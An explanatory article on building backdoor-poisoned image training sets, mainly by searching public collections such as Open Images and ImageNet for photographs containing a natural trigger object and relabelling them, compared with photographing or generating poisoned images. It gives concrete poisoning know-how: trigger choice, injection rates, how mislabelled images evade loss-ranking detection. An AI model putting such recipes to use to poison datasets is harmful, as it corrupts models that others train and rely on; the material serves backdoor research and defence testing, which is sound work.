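# Building backdoor-poisoned training sets from existing labelled image collections

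## What a backdoor training set contains

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model so that it gives a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, is present, and normal answers otherwise. Most research on backdoors in image recognition uses triggers that an attacker edits into a picture, such as a small square in one corner. Less of it uses real objects photographed in the scene, largely because suitable photographs are scarce. To make a model react to pencils, for example, a researcher needs many pictures of other things with a pencil beside them. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proposed looking for such pictures in large public collections, including ImageNet and Open Images, and changing their labels. The resulting training set has one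 part with true labels and another with false ones.

### How wrong labels plant a backdoor

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each possible class, such as "table", "chair" or "notebook". Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Training sets the parameters using pictures with known labels, so nobody has to write rules for what a table looks like. For each picture, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the loss. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoors of this kind, describes the goal as finding the parameters with the smallest total loss over all training pictures, though in practice the procedure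 only approximates them.

Training does not check whether the labels are correct. If every photograph of a table is labelled "chair", the model minimises its loss by classifying tables as chairs. If only some tables are mislabelled, and those tables share a visible feature that the others lack, the model can lower its loss by using that feature to tell the two groups apart, and the feature then works as a trigger.

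A fairly small number of wrong labels can be enough to plant a backdoor. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that standard training gives more weight to pictures the model currently handles badly. A picture of a table labelled "chair" gets this extra weight until the model finds some way to account for the label.

### The clean part and the poisoned part

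Wenger and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies household objects. The clean images in its training set are photographs of tables without pencils, labelled "table", photographs of chairs, labelled "chair", and so on for the other classes. The poisoned images are photographs of tables with a pencil on them, labelled "chair". The pencil is the trigger, and "chair" is the target label, the wrong answer the model should learn to give.

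With D_c for the clean part and D_p for the poisoned part, Wenger and colleagues write the training objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell\big(y, F_\theta(x)\big)\ +\ \sum_{(x_p,y_p)\in D_p} \ell\big(y_p, F_\theta(x_p)\big)$$

Here F_θ is the model with parameters θ, and ℓ is the loss. The first sum runs over clean images x with their true labels y, and the second runs over poisoned images x_p with the target label y_p. Both sums use the same loss, so training proceeds as usual. In this setting the attacker only supplies data, and whoever runs the training may not know that the set includes poisoned images.

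The injection rate, ρ, is the number of poisoned images divided by the total number of training images. With 200 clean images and 50 poisoned ones, it is 50/250, or 0.2. Dividing the objective by the total number of images gives the quantity to minimise as (1 − ρ) times the average loss on clean images plus ρ times the average loss on poisoned images. The higher the rate, the more this quantity increases if the model ignores the pencil.

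Wenger and colleagues use a poisoning rate of 20 percent in most of their experiments, which is high for the field. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed only about 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, a rate below 0.01 percent. But those 50 images all carried the same pattern, while pencils in found photographs differ in colour, size and angle, which is probably part of why Wenger and colleagues use more poisoned images.

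The model learns from the clean images to tell tables from chairs, and from the poisoned images to label a table with a pencil as a chair. The pencil has no special effect without the poisoned images. If the training set contains no clean tables, training doesn't push the model to use the pencil, because labelling every table as a chair fits the data just as well. The model would then mislabel ordinary tables too, and anyone who tested it on them would notice.

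In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained a model to classify any picture with a certain pixel pattern as a bird. They had to add 20,000 ordinary images to the training set, because with fewer, the model classified most pictures as birds, whether or not they had the pattern.

In the pencil example, if only tables carry the false label, the training set leaves open how the model should label a notebook with a pencil beside it. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) distinguish triggers that work on one class from triggers that work on every class. To make the first kind, they also placed the trigger on pictures of other classes and kept the true labels. Wenger and colleagues want a trigger with wider effect. In their sets, a pencil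 appears with desks, notebooks, glasses and other objects, and all of these pictures carry the same target label, so that the model gives that label to any picture with a pencil in it.

### Digital and physical triggers, false and true labels

A digital trigger is an edit made to an image file after the photograph is taken, whereas a physical trigger is a real object in the photographed scene. A model can be trained on a digital trigger and then respond to a physical one. In their traffic-sign experiments, Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto stop signs in existing training photographs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence, though a single photograph is weak evidence. The researchers also acknowledged that they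 could match the pasted squares to the size of each sign but not to the camera's angle. Training photographs that contain the real object avoid this problem.

Poisoned images also differ in whether their labels are correct. The table with the pencil is labelled as a chair, which anyone looking at it can see is wrong. Other attacks leave every label correct. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the common names "dirty-label" and "clean-label" for the two types. The second name can be confusing, because a clean-label image can still be poisoned.

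Backdoor training sets made from unedited photographs, such as those Wenger and colleagues build from existing collections, rely on false labels, even though mislabelled images stand out. Turner and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000 training images, ranked all the images by the loss that a separately trained model gave them, and found about 20 of the 100 among the top 300. Keeping the labels correct avoids this problem, but adding a trigger to correctly labelled images hardly works. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack passed 50 percent success for just one class, even at the highest share of poisoned images they tried. The model could recognise those images from their ordinary content, so the trigger added little useful information. They made the attack work by altering the images so that their ordinary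 content was harder to recognise, which is not an option for a researcher who wants unedited photographs.

### Clean accuracy and trigger accuracy

A working backdoor needs both high clean accuracy and high trigger accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model labels correctly. Trigger accuracy, which much of the literature calls attack success rate, is the share of test images with the trigger that the model gives the target label. High trigger accuracy therefore means that the model reliably mislabels images with the trigger. In the running example, clean accuracy is measured on images of tables, chairs and notebooks without pencils, and trigger accuracy is the share of tables with a pencil that the model labels "chair".

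Definitions of trigger accuracy differ in whether they exclude test images whose true label is the target class. Turner and colleagues exclude these images, but the formula in Abbasi and colleagues does not. Without the exclusion, if the target class is "chair" and the trigger is a pencil, a photograph of a chair with a pencil on it would count as a success for the backdoor even though the model has only given the right answer.

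Clean accuracy and trigger accuracy have to be reported together, because a model that answers "chair" to everything has perfect trigger accuracy when "chair" is the target label. The early results were striking because both could be high together. In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normal model's, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor. Trigger accuracy never fell below 99.9 percent.

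### From edited pixels to found photographs

Physical triggers appeared almost as early as digital ones. In the same year as *BadNets*, Chen and colleagues used only the training data to plant a backdoor in a face-recognition model, with a particular pair of reading glasses as the trigger. The model identified different people who wore the glasses in front of a camera as the person the attacker had chosen, while a different pair had no effect.

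Bagdasaryan and colleagues then moved closer to using unmodified photographs. They described "semantic" backdoors, which respond to features of the scene, so nobody has to modify the digital image at test time. The feature may occur without the attacker's help, like a certain car colour, or it may be something only the attacker introduces, like a special hat. For their experiments, they chose three features that already appeared in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images: 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of walls with vertical stripes. The target label for all of them was "bird". Each training batch of 64 images contained 20 backdoor images and 44 ordinary ones.

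This already follows the table-and-pencil recipe of putting existing pictures under a new label, but the results only partly support that recipe. Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked on federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the copies. Their attacker was one participant who submitted a deliberately scaled-up model, and the backdoor reached almost 100 percent success with that single submission. Poisoned data without the scaling failed in the same test. They also held back only three images per feature and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of those three, which is weak evidence of how the model would treat a green car it had never seen.

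The distinction between "semantic" and "physical" triggers remains unclear. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) defines a physical trigger as one the attacker must add to the scene, and a semantic trigger as one that can already be there. Under these definitions, a pencil on a table could be either, depending on whether the attacker put it there.

Later work on physical triggers mostly went back to taking photographs. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers with seven objects for *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), an effort few groups would want to repeat for every new trigger.

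In response to this difficulty, Wenger and colleagues reasoned in 2022 that public collections hold so many photographs of two or more objects that some collections must already contain images usable as poison. A collection with enough photographs of tables with pencils, and enough of tables without them, needs only new labels. They first circulated the work as *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), and they use that name for a trigger together with the classes it can poison and the clean and poisoned images found for them. They say they were the first to identify such datasets. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already relabelled found images, such as those of green cars, but they had picked three features by hand and had at most a few dozen pictures of each. Wenger and colleagues' new claim was that a systematic search would find many usable triggers, each with several classes to poison and enough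 images to train on.

### Another meaning of "natural backdoor"

"Natural backdoor" also has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with the first because both appeared in 2022. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) use the phrase for a weakness in a model that nobody has poisoned. They found 315 such weaknesses in 56 models downloaded from the internet, and attribute them mainly to the make-up of the training data. In one ordinary ImageNet model, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels sent almost 94 percent of the validation images to a single wrong class. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives a tennis ball as an example of an everyday object that is a naturally occurring trigger for ImageNet. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) still uses the phrase this way, applying it to language models for program code that learn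 shortcuts from clean but biased data.

Wenger and colleagues use "natural" to describe the photograph. The backdoor itself is deliberate, and someone has to change labels to create it. Tao and colleagues use the word for backdoors that can exist even when all the labels are correct and no one intended them. Reese and colleagues, whose example is a model that associates cows with grass, prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan", their word for a backdoor, implies intent.

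The distinction matters when testing defences. Reese and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that natural vulnerabilities caused false alarms in their programme's detection contest. In most rounds, between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the competing teams. One collection could also produce both sorts of natural backdoor. If most of its pencils lie beside notebooks, a model may tend to predict "notebook" when an image contains a pencil, even if nobody has changed a label.

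## Photographing, generating or searching: what each route costs

A researcher who needs pictures of tables with pencils on them can photograph them, generate them with an image model, or search for them in an existing collection. The clean part of the training set is usually easy to assemble, since public collections contain many pictures of tables. Most of the effort goes into the poisoned part, as Wenger and colleagues pointed out in 2022.

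### Photographing

In face recognition each person is a class, so the number of photographs grows with the number of people times the number of triggers. In 2020, Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with each of seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They used a phone camera, indoors and outdoors, against different backgrounds. Of the 3,205 photographs, 535 show no trigger and 2,670 show one, which is about 38 for each pairing of a person with a trigger. At that rate, an eleventh volunteer would have required about 270 more trigger photographs, and an eighth trigger about 380 more. The team also had to photograph people with 26 other accessories for a follow-up test of whether similar objects set off the backdoor by accident.

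*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) followed the same design on a larger scale. The team also used ten volunteers and seven facial accessories, but took 21,238 photographs over two months: 3,344 without a trigger, 9,790 with one, and 8,104 more to test for accidental activation. Their attack leaves the training labels correct, whereas Wenger and colleagues relabel their images, but the camera work is much the same. The published version, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026), still relies on sets the team collected itself.

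Dao and colleagues also collected 2,000 pictures of cats, 500 of them plain and 1,500 with a tennis ball, a phone or a book, and added them to a public collection of 45 other kinds of mammal. They needed trigger photographs for only one class because they only wanted the trigger to work on cats. For it to work on every class, they would have needed to photograph the trigger with each of the other mammals too, including sea lions and tapirs.

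Photographing volunteers counts as research on people, so a university ethics board normally has to approve the project before it starts. In these experiments, the photos identify the volunteers and also become training data for a recognition model. The board checks that participants know this and have agreed to it, and that the pictures are kept safe. In the 2020 study, all ten volunteers gave written consent, and the images stayed on a secure server where only the research team used them. Yang, La and colleagues (2023) say in *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* that such approvals are often time-consuming and that work with animals needs them too.

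Privacy also makes photographed sets hard to share, so each new group has to take its own photographs. Dao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no public benchmark for physical backdoors existed, although the 3,205 face photographs were by then four years old. They released their own cat pictures with triggers, but not their face pictures.

Photographing objects avoids most of this. In a smaller experiment in the same 2020 study, Wenger and colleagues used nine classes of everyday things, such as backpacks, mugs and running shoes. For each class, they combined 120 clean images from ImageNet with 40 of their own photographs of objects around them with a yellow smiley sticker attached. This required 360 photographs and no volunteers. But because the clean and poisoned images come from different places, a model trained on them could do well partly by recognising the researchers' rooms or camera,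 and the experiment does not rule this out.

### Generating

Yang and colleagues use a simple sum to argue against photographing. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so an injection rate of 5 percent requires

$$0.05 \times 1{,}300{,}000 = 65{,}000$$

poisoned images. They call this impractical, and impossible for most attackers. It is about 20 times the size of the 2020 face set, but only about three times what Dao and colleagues photographed in two months. The number of pictures is therefore not the main obstacle. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them animals, and someone would have to find examples of each and put the trigger beside them. The sum also describes a much larger experiment than the one Yang and colleagues ran themselves, which had five classes.

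Their method builds on an earlier one, known as VSSC after the four properties its triggers should have. It comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. For image classification, it works as follows:

1. The researchers give the language model GPT-4 the names of the classes and ask for common objects that would look natural beside them.
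2. They try out each suggested object by inserting it into a small sample of images, and keep it only if at least half of the results are good enough. For a set of 15 dog breeds, "red flower" and "harness" were among the objects that passed.
3. An image-editing model inserts the chosen object into the images selected for poisoning.
4. GPT-4 then examines each edited image and answers whether the object is there and whether it fits the background. If an image fails, the editing model tries again, up to three times, before the researchers discard it.

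To allow for failures, Wang and colleagues start with one and a half times as many images as they need. The dog set has 19,500 training images, so an injection rate of 5 percent requires 975 finished images, and they would start with about 1,460. If each of those needed three tries, the editing model would run about 4,400 times. Extra images and retries are not enough if the object is badly chosen. When they aimed for a rate of 10 percent with "food bag", an object that had failed the trial in step 2, they reported only 0.91 percent.

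Yang and colleagues changed the first step so that the suggestions depend on the pictures as well as the class names. They asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, for five objects that would suit each image, and counted how often it suggested each object. They recommend objects suggested for 10 to 50 percent of the images, because a more common object would set off the backdoor too often and a rarer one would look out of place. For a set of dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs, they chose "book" this way and added "tennis ball" on their own judgement.

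They then produced the pictures in two ways, both with diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, guided by text. The first method edits the original images with an instruction to add a tennis ball, and the second, which needs only the class names, creates whole pictures from a description. A scoring model called ImageReward, which estimates how much people would like an image and how well it matches a caption, ranks the results so that the worst can be dropped. Editing keeps most of the original photograph, while the created pictures tended to have larger triggers in the foreground. Both methods sometimes left out the trigger or the main object, or made parts of the picture look unnatural.

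Generating works well when many images are needed. Wang and colleagues poisoned about 5,000 images, 1 percent of a collection of roughly 500,000 face photographs, without asking anyone to pose. But the faces still belonged to real people, whose pictures the collection's makers had gathered from the web.

Testing still requires real photographs, because a generated picture cannot show how a model reacts to a real object. Wang and colleagues gathered 100 real pictures for each trigger in their classification tests, taking most with a phone and finding the rest on social media. For the face tests, they photographed participants and obtained ethics approval. Yang and colleagues also tested on real photographs, where models trained on pictures generated from scratch were much less accurate.

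Both pipelines date from 2023, and image editors have improved since. Wang and colleagues had already found that a better editor produced a more effective trigger. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes a diffusion editor that changes mainly a marked region of a road scene, which reduces unwanted changes elsewhere. But it reports that diffusion models can still distort lane markings right next to the region, and these markings are what a lane-detection model is supposed to find.

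Photographing the trigger once and pasting it into existing images takes less work. Wenger and colleagues tried this in 2020 with sunglasses and a bandana, and the resulting models responded to the real objects about as well as to the pasted ones. But Wang and colleagues got higher trigger accuracy on real photographs when a diffusion model inserted the object than when they pasted it. According to *BadDet+* (2026), a 2024 study by Doan and colleagues found that backdoors trained with synthetic triggers carried over poorly to real scenes such as traffic signs, and added pictures of real triggers to the training data to improve them. The results may differ because sunglasses always sit in the same place on a face, while an object on the street appears at many distances and angles. *DETOUR* (2026) addresses this variation by using a real mug as the trigger, captured from several viewpoints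 and inserted into images at many positions and sizes.

### Searching

Searching means filtering an existing collection for images that already contain the trigger, instead of photographing or generating new ones. *CIS-BA* (2025) does this for object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them. Its trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. A filter found this arrangement in 1,779 of the 118,287 training images in MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, for an injection rate of 1.5 percent. The researchers needed new footage only for testing, and filmed nine videos with a phone.

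The filter needs a record of what is in each picture. People have already checked the object labels in Open Images, so a researcher can use that work for free. ImageNet has only one main label per image, so in 2022 Wenger and colleagues used machine-made object lists from another research group and labelled 20 images by hand to decide how far to trust them. They also checked the candidate triggers by eye and removed body parts and other human-related classes, because these get into photographs by accident. They trained their models on a single graphics processor, an expense that every route shares.

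Searching existing collections doesn't require volunteers to sign anything, and the 2022 paper lists both ImageNet and Open Images as openly licensed. The pictures still include people, especially when the trigger is an item of clothing such as jeans. A new training set also inherits the original collection's flaws, and Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that their sets may carry over known biases from both sources.

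The larger drawback of searching is that it gives less control over the trigger. A photographer can pick any object within reach and an image model can attempt almost anything, but a search can return only what is already in the collection. The version of Open Images that Wenger and colleagues used has 483 object classes. Their searches found nine different objects that could poison at least five classes, with at least 200 clean and 50 poisoned images for each: wheels, chairs, glasses, jeans, dresses, suits, sunglasses, tyres and houseplants. Wang and colleagues criticise the approach in general because a collection may contain no suitable trigger. Their own method has a milder version of the same problem, since no editor can make a dog harness look natural on a lorry.

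The number of images is fixed too. In one example from Open Images, jeans appear with five other classes, including guitars and motorcycles, in 81 to 268 pictures per class. A researcher who needs 300 per class would have to photograph the rest, and the set would then mix existing and new images.

Researchers who use found photographs can't control what the trigger looks like or where it appears. The yellow sticker used in 2020 was the same bright object in every photograph, but jeans in found pictures vary in colour and cut, and may fill half the frame or show only at the edge. Wenger and colleagues describe their found sets as much less standardised than the sticker set, and the backdoors they trained on them were somewhat weaker. But found photographs come from many people and places, a variety that a small team with one phone would struggle to match.

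### How large the saving is

Wenger and colleagues say searching takes "minimal effort", and Yang and colleagues say their method lets researchers create a set "effortlessly". Neither they nor Wang and colleagues measured the time or money saved. The table compares four of the sets.

| Set | Images with a trigger | Choice of triggers | Permissions | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, photographed, Wenger and colleagues (2020) | 2,670 | Objects the team could buy | Ethics approval and written consent; images private | "Months" |
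| Faces, photographed, Dao and colleagues | 9,790, plus 8,104 for extra tests | Objects the team could buy | Ethics approval and consent; images private | Two months |
| Dogs, edited, Wang and colleagues | About 975 at a 5 percent injection rate | Objects that the editor can insert convincingly | Existing public images; new photographs for testing | None |
| Objects, found, Wenger and colleagues (2022) | At least 50 per class | Objects already common in the collection | Licence of the collection | None |

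The estimate of "months" comes from the 2022 paper, which cites correspondence with the team behind the 2020 face set. Five people are authors of both papers, so they were in a good position to know, but they were also arguing for a faster method. Calendar time is also a poor measure of labour. Dao and colleagues took more than six times as many photographs in two months, and neither team reports how many people worked on the photographs or for how long.

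The case for searching therefore rests on comparing descriptions of the work. The comparison still shows fairly convincingly that relabelling a found photograph takes less time than arranging and taking a new one. It is much weaker on total effort, because the first search also required someone to develop the method and write the software. Later users can skip most of that because Wenger and colleagues released their code and sample sets, though they could not release the faces.

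The evidence does not settle whether searching or generating takes less work. Generating requires thousands of runs of an image model and a check on each result, while searching requires good annotations and a collection where the trigger already appears with the desired classes. A researcher who already has Open Images and is willing to use jeans as the trigger will probably do less work by searching. One who needs a red flower next to 15 breeds of dog will probably have to generate the pictures.

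### Which questions suit each route

Photographing is worth the effort when a study has to change one thing and hold the rest steady. In 2020, Wenger and colleagues found that other sunglasses rarely triggered their sunglasses backdoor, and suspected that this was because three of the volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs. When they removed those three people and trained new models, all 15 other pairs they tested triggered the backdoor every time. They could run this test because they had photographs of the same people with and without each object, and could photograph more accessories as needed. Such photographs are also the best final check on a backdoor trained with generated images.

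Image editing suits questions about the trigger, such as how its size or type affects the backdoor, because a researcher can put different objects into the same picture and compare the results. It also suits pairings that are rare in real photographs. Conclusions about real objects still need support from real photographs.

Searching suits questions about variety, such as whether a model can learn a trigger that looks different in every picture, whether the backdoor works across many unrelated classes, and whether a defence developed on neat, identical triggers also works on untidy ones. It is a poor choice for studying one particular object or the effect of its position, unless the collection contains enough suitable pictures.

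## Choosing a collection and listing the objects in each image

A researcher needs a list of the objects in each image, called a multi-label annotation, to separate images of tables with a pencil from images of tables without one. The collection must also contain at least 50 images of each class with the trigger, the minimum that Wenger and colleagues set. They name the accuracy of the object lists as one of two key limitations of their method.

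Earlier in 2022, *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) used object lists for another purpose, dividing Visual Genome, a collection of about 113,000 photographs, by context. It split the pictures of each class by what else was in them, so that cats fell into groups such as "cat with sink" and "cat with fence". This produced 12,868 groups from 410 classes, averaging about 200 images each. A backdoor set instead keeps the accompanying object the same and varies the main object. Liang and Zou also kept every label true, because they wanted to test whether a model that has learned to recognise cats in one setting still recognises them in another.

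### Open Images and ImageNet

Wenger and colleagues searched two collections, for which they give these figures:

| | Open Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Object classes | 483 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Average objects per image | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| Labels supplied | List of objects, checked by people | One main label |

The figures for Open Images are approximate. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) reports 600 object classes and an average of 8.4 boxes per training image, where a box is a rectangle around one object. Three chairs usually get three boxes, so the average number of different classes per image should be lower still. Wenger and colleagues do not explain the difference.

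The number of objects per image matters because an image with k different objects contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. For example, ten objects make 45 pairs, while three make only three. If every image had exactly the average number of objects, all of different classes, Open Images would have about 630 images for each possible pair of classes, and ImageNet about seven. Real counts are very uneven, and the method needs only some pairs to be common. Wenger and colleagues list more candidate triggers for ImageNet than for Open Images, 25 against nine, when they require at least five classes to poison. ImageNet has twice as many classes, and the classes poisoned with a given trigger must also rarely appear with one another, which is probably easier to achieve when images show few objects.

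The two collections differ partly because their makers gathered images differently. An ImageNet label often reflects the search term used to find the image. The Open Images team started from photographs on Flickr, without a list of classes, and removed those that also appeared elsewhere on the internet. This left a high proportion of complex scenes.

### Open Images has few wrong labels but many missing ones

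People could not check millions of images for every possible object, so Kuznetsova and colleagues had dozens of classifiers propose labels for the training images, and people then confirmed or rejected the labels. For each object class confirmed in an image, annotators drew boxes around every example they could see.

An object may be missing from an image's list because someone checked and found it absent, or because nobody checked. Kuznetsova and colleagues treat the unchecked cases as unknown. Wenger and colleagues describe each image with a 1 for every class it contains and a 0 for every other class, so they can't mark a class as unknown.

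Unknown cases are common. Two experts searched 100 random Open Images pictures for unlabelled objects, and Kuznetsova and colleagues estimate from this that the lists contain only 43 percent of the object classes present. Leaving out objects that are very small or mostly hidden raises the figure to 59 percent. The shortfall is far too large to be due to chance, even with a sample of only 100 images.

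The labels that do exist are mostly right. In a check of more than 26,000 boxes from 150 classes, only 1.1 percent had the wrong class. But the mistakes were concentrated in a few classes, such as "bidet" (86 percent wrong, mostly because the boxes showed toilets), "cello" (55 percent) and "coffee table" (35 percent). Anyone who wants to use a particular class should look at its images first.

A correct label can also refer to an object too small to be useful. In Open Images, 43 percent of boxes cover less than 1 percent of the image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, such an object occupies at most about 22 by 22 pixels.

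### A model made the object lists for ImageNet

Making object lists for ImageNet by hand would have been very slow. In one earlier project, five experts needed more than three months to label 2,000 images. At that pace, the whole training set would have taken them about 160 years. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, used a model instead. They wanted to improve ordinary training, in which a classifier usually sees random sections of each picture and the labelled object may lie outside the section. Wenger and colleagues then turned the model's output into object lists. Together, the two teams' work took these steps:

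1. Yun and colleagues chose EfficientNet-L2, a strong classifier that had also trained on about 300 million other images, and ran it on every ImageNet training picture.
2. A classifier like this normally computes features for each cell of a 15 by 15 grid, averages them over the whole picture and scores the 1,000 classes once. Yun and colleagues removed the averaging, so the model scored the classes separately in each cell.
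3. They kept only the five highest-scoring classes, which cut the storage from about 1 terabyte to 10 gigabytes. Running the model took about 10 hours on one graphics processor.
4. Wenger and colleagues converted the five scores in each cell into confidences between 0 and 1.
5. They set a threshold of 0.994 and counted an object as present when its confidence was high enough.

It may seem odd that a model trained on single labels can find several objects. Yun and colleagues explain this with the loss function. Suppose that pictures of an ox beside a barn carry the label "ox" half the time and "barn" the other half. The average loss on these pictures is

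$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{ox}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{barn}}$$

where the two p's are the probabilities that the model gives to each class. The loss is lowest when both are one half, so the inconsistent labels teach the model to give weight to both objects. The grid then helps to separate them, because "ox" scores highest in the cells around the ox and "barn" in the cells around the barn.

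The conversion in step 4 uses a standard formula called softmax. If the five scores in a cell are s₁ to s₅, the confidence for class i is

$$c_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}+e^{s_5}}$$

The five confidences add up to 1, even in a cell that shows only a blank wall. At most one class per cell can therefore reach 0.994, and its score has to be at least 5.1 points above the next one, since ln(0.994/0.006) ≈ 5.1. An image gets several objects on its list only if each of them reaches 0.994 in a different cell. This probably makes small triggers that lie on top of larger objects less likely to be listed. A pencil on a table shares every cell it touches with the table, and if their scores in a cell are close, neither counts as present there.

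To choose the threshold, Wenger and colleagues labelled 20 random images by hand and tried every value from 0.900 to 1.000 in steps of 0.001. Lower thresholds produced too many false positives (listed objects that were absent), and higher ones produced too many misses. At 0.994 the two errors were roughly equal, with 14 false positives and 16 misses. If the 20 images had the average of 2.9 listed objects each, about 24 percent of the listed objects were absent, and about 27 percent of the objects present were missed. Twenty images are too few to estimate these rates precisely or to measure how well the model recognises any particular trigger among 1,000 classes.

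### What each error does to the training set

If the list omits a pencil that is in a photograph of a table, the photograph goes into the clean part with the label "table". This contradicts the poisoned images and weakens the backdoor. If the list includes a pencil that is not there, a photograph of a table goes into the poisoned part with the label "chair". The model then learns to mislabel some tables without any trigger, which lowers clean accuracy.

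Suppose that a collection has 1,000 photographs of tables, of which 100 also show a pencil. With invented error rates, if the annotation misses the pencil in 30 percent of those 100 photographs and lists a pencil in 2 percent of the other 900, it is wrong for 48 photographs, 30 with a pencil and 18 without.

| Invented example | Pencil present | No pencil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil listed: poisoned part, label "chair" | 70 | 18 | 88 |
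| Pencil not listed: clean part, label "table" | 30 | 882 | 912 |

About 20 percent of the poisoned images lack the trigger, and 3 percent of the clean images contain it. If the researcher draws 200 clean and 50 poisoned images at random, the training set will have about 40 tables with a pencil labelled "chair" and seven labelled "table". Of the tables without a pencil, about 193 will be labelled "table" and 10 "chair". Most labels still correspond to whether a pencil is present, so a model could probably learn the backdoor.

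The outcome depends heavily on how common the trigger is. Let q be the share of a class's photographs that really show the trigger, m the share of triggers that the annotation misses, and f the share of trigger-free photographs in which it wrongly lists one. Then

$$\text{share of poisoned part without the trigger} = \frac{f(1-q)}{f(1-q)+(1-m)q}$$

$$\text{share of clean part with the trigger} = \frac{mq}{mq+(1-f)(1-q)}$$

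With the same invented error rates, if only 2 percent of the tables have a pencil, about 58 percent of the images in the poisoned part have no trigger. When the trigger is rare, a false positive rate that seems low can still ruin the poisoned part.

Missed labels do more damage when the trigger is very common. One of the sets that Wenger and colleagues found in Open Images uses wheels as the trigger, and its classes to poison include wheelchairs, skateboards, ambulances and limousines. Most photographs of a wheelchair show at least one wheel, so many of the clean images probably contain wheels that nobody labelled. If 95 percent of wheelchair photographs showed a wheel and the lists missed the wheel in 30 percent of those, about 85 percent of the "clean" wheelchair images would contain the trigger. Wenger and colleagues don't report how many such images there are. A researcher could avoid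 the problem by using only clean images in which an annotator has confirmed that the trigger is absent, but this would leave far fewer to choose from.

Annotation errors also affect testing if the same lists are used to select the test images. When an image listed as containing the trigger doesn't contain it and the model correctly answers "table", the result counts as a failure of the backdoor. Missing labels also distort the co-occurrence graph, because two classes may seem to appear together less often than they do.

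### Checking and replacing the lists

Even well-known collections have many label errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing. About 12 percent had a wrong original label, a third showed more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8 percent showed no ImageNet class. Error rates may differ in the training images, from which most of a backdoor set would come.

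The annotators drew 96,051 boxes, or about 1.9 per image, compared with 2.9 objects per image in the machine-made lists. The 20 hand-labelled images don't suggest that the model listed many absent objects, since misses slightly outnumbered false positives. The definition of an object probably explains part of the gap. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, but found that the result depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they then asked only for objects that stand out at first sight. A researcher looking for triggers also has to decide whether to count a barely visible pencil.

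Other collections have omissions too. According to *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a careful re-annotation of MS-COCO (COCO) found up to 40 percent more objects, most of them small, partly hidden or tightly packed.

Newer models called open-vocabulary detectors, which locate objects from a written list of names, make it cheap to list the objects in almost any collection. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, estimate that such a detector can label COCO's training images for 42 cents, compared with about $30,600 for a commercial annotation service. They measured quality with the F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels with the share of objects found and reaches 1 when both are perfect. The best score was 0.785 on a collection with 20 classes, 0.640 on COCO with 80, and only 0.215 on one with 1,203, many of them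 rare. A match also required a reasonably accurate box, which a backdoor set does not need. Still, the drop suggests that labels may be less reliable when searching for hundreds of possible triggers at once. Griffin and colleagues also advise against high confidence thresholds, which leave too many objects unlabelled.

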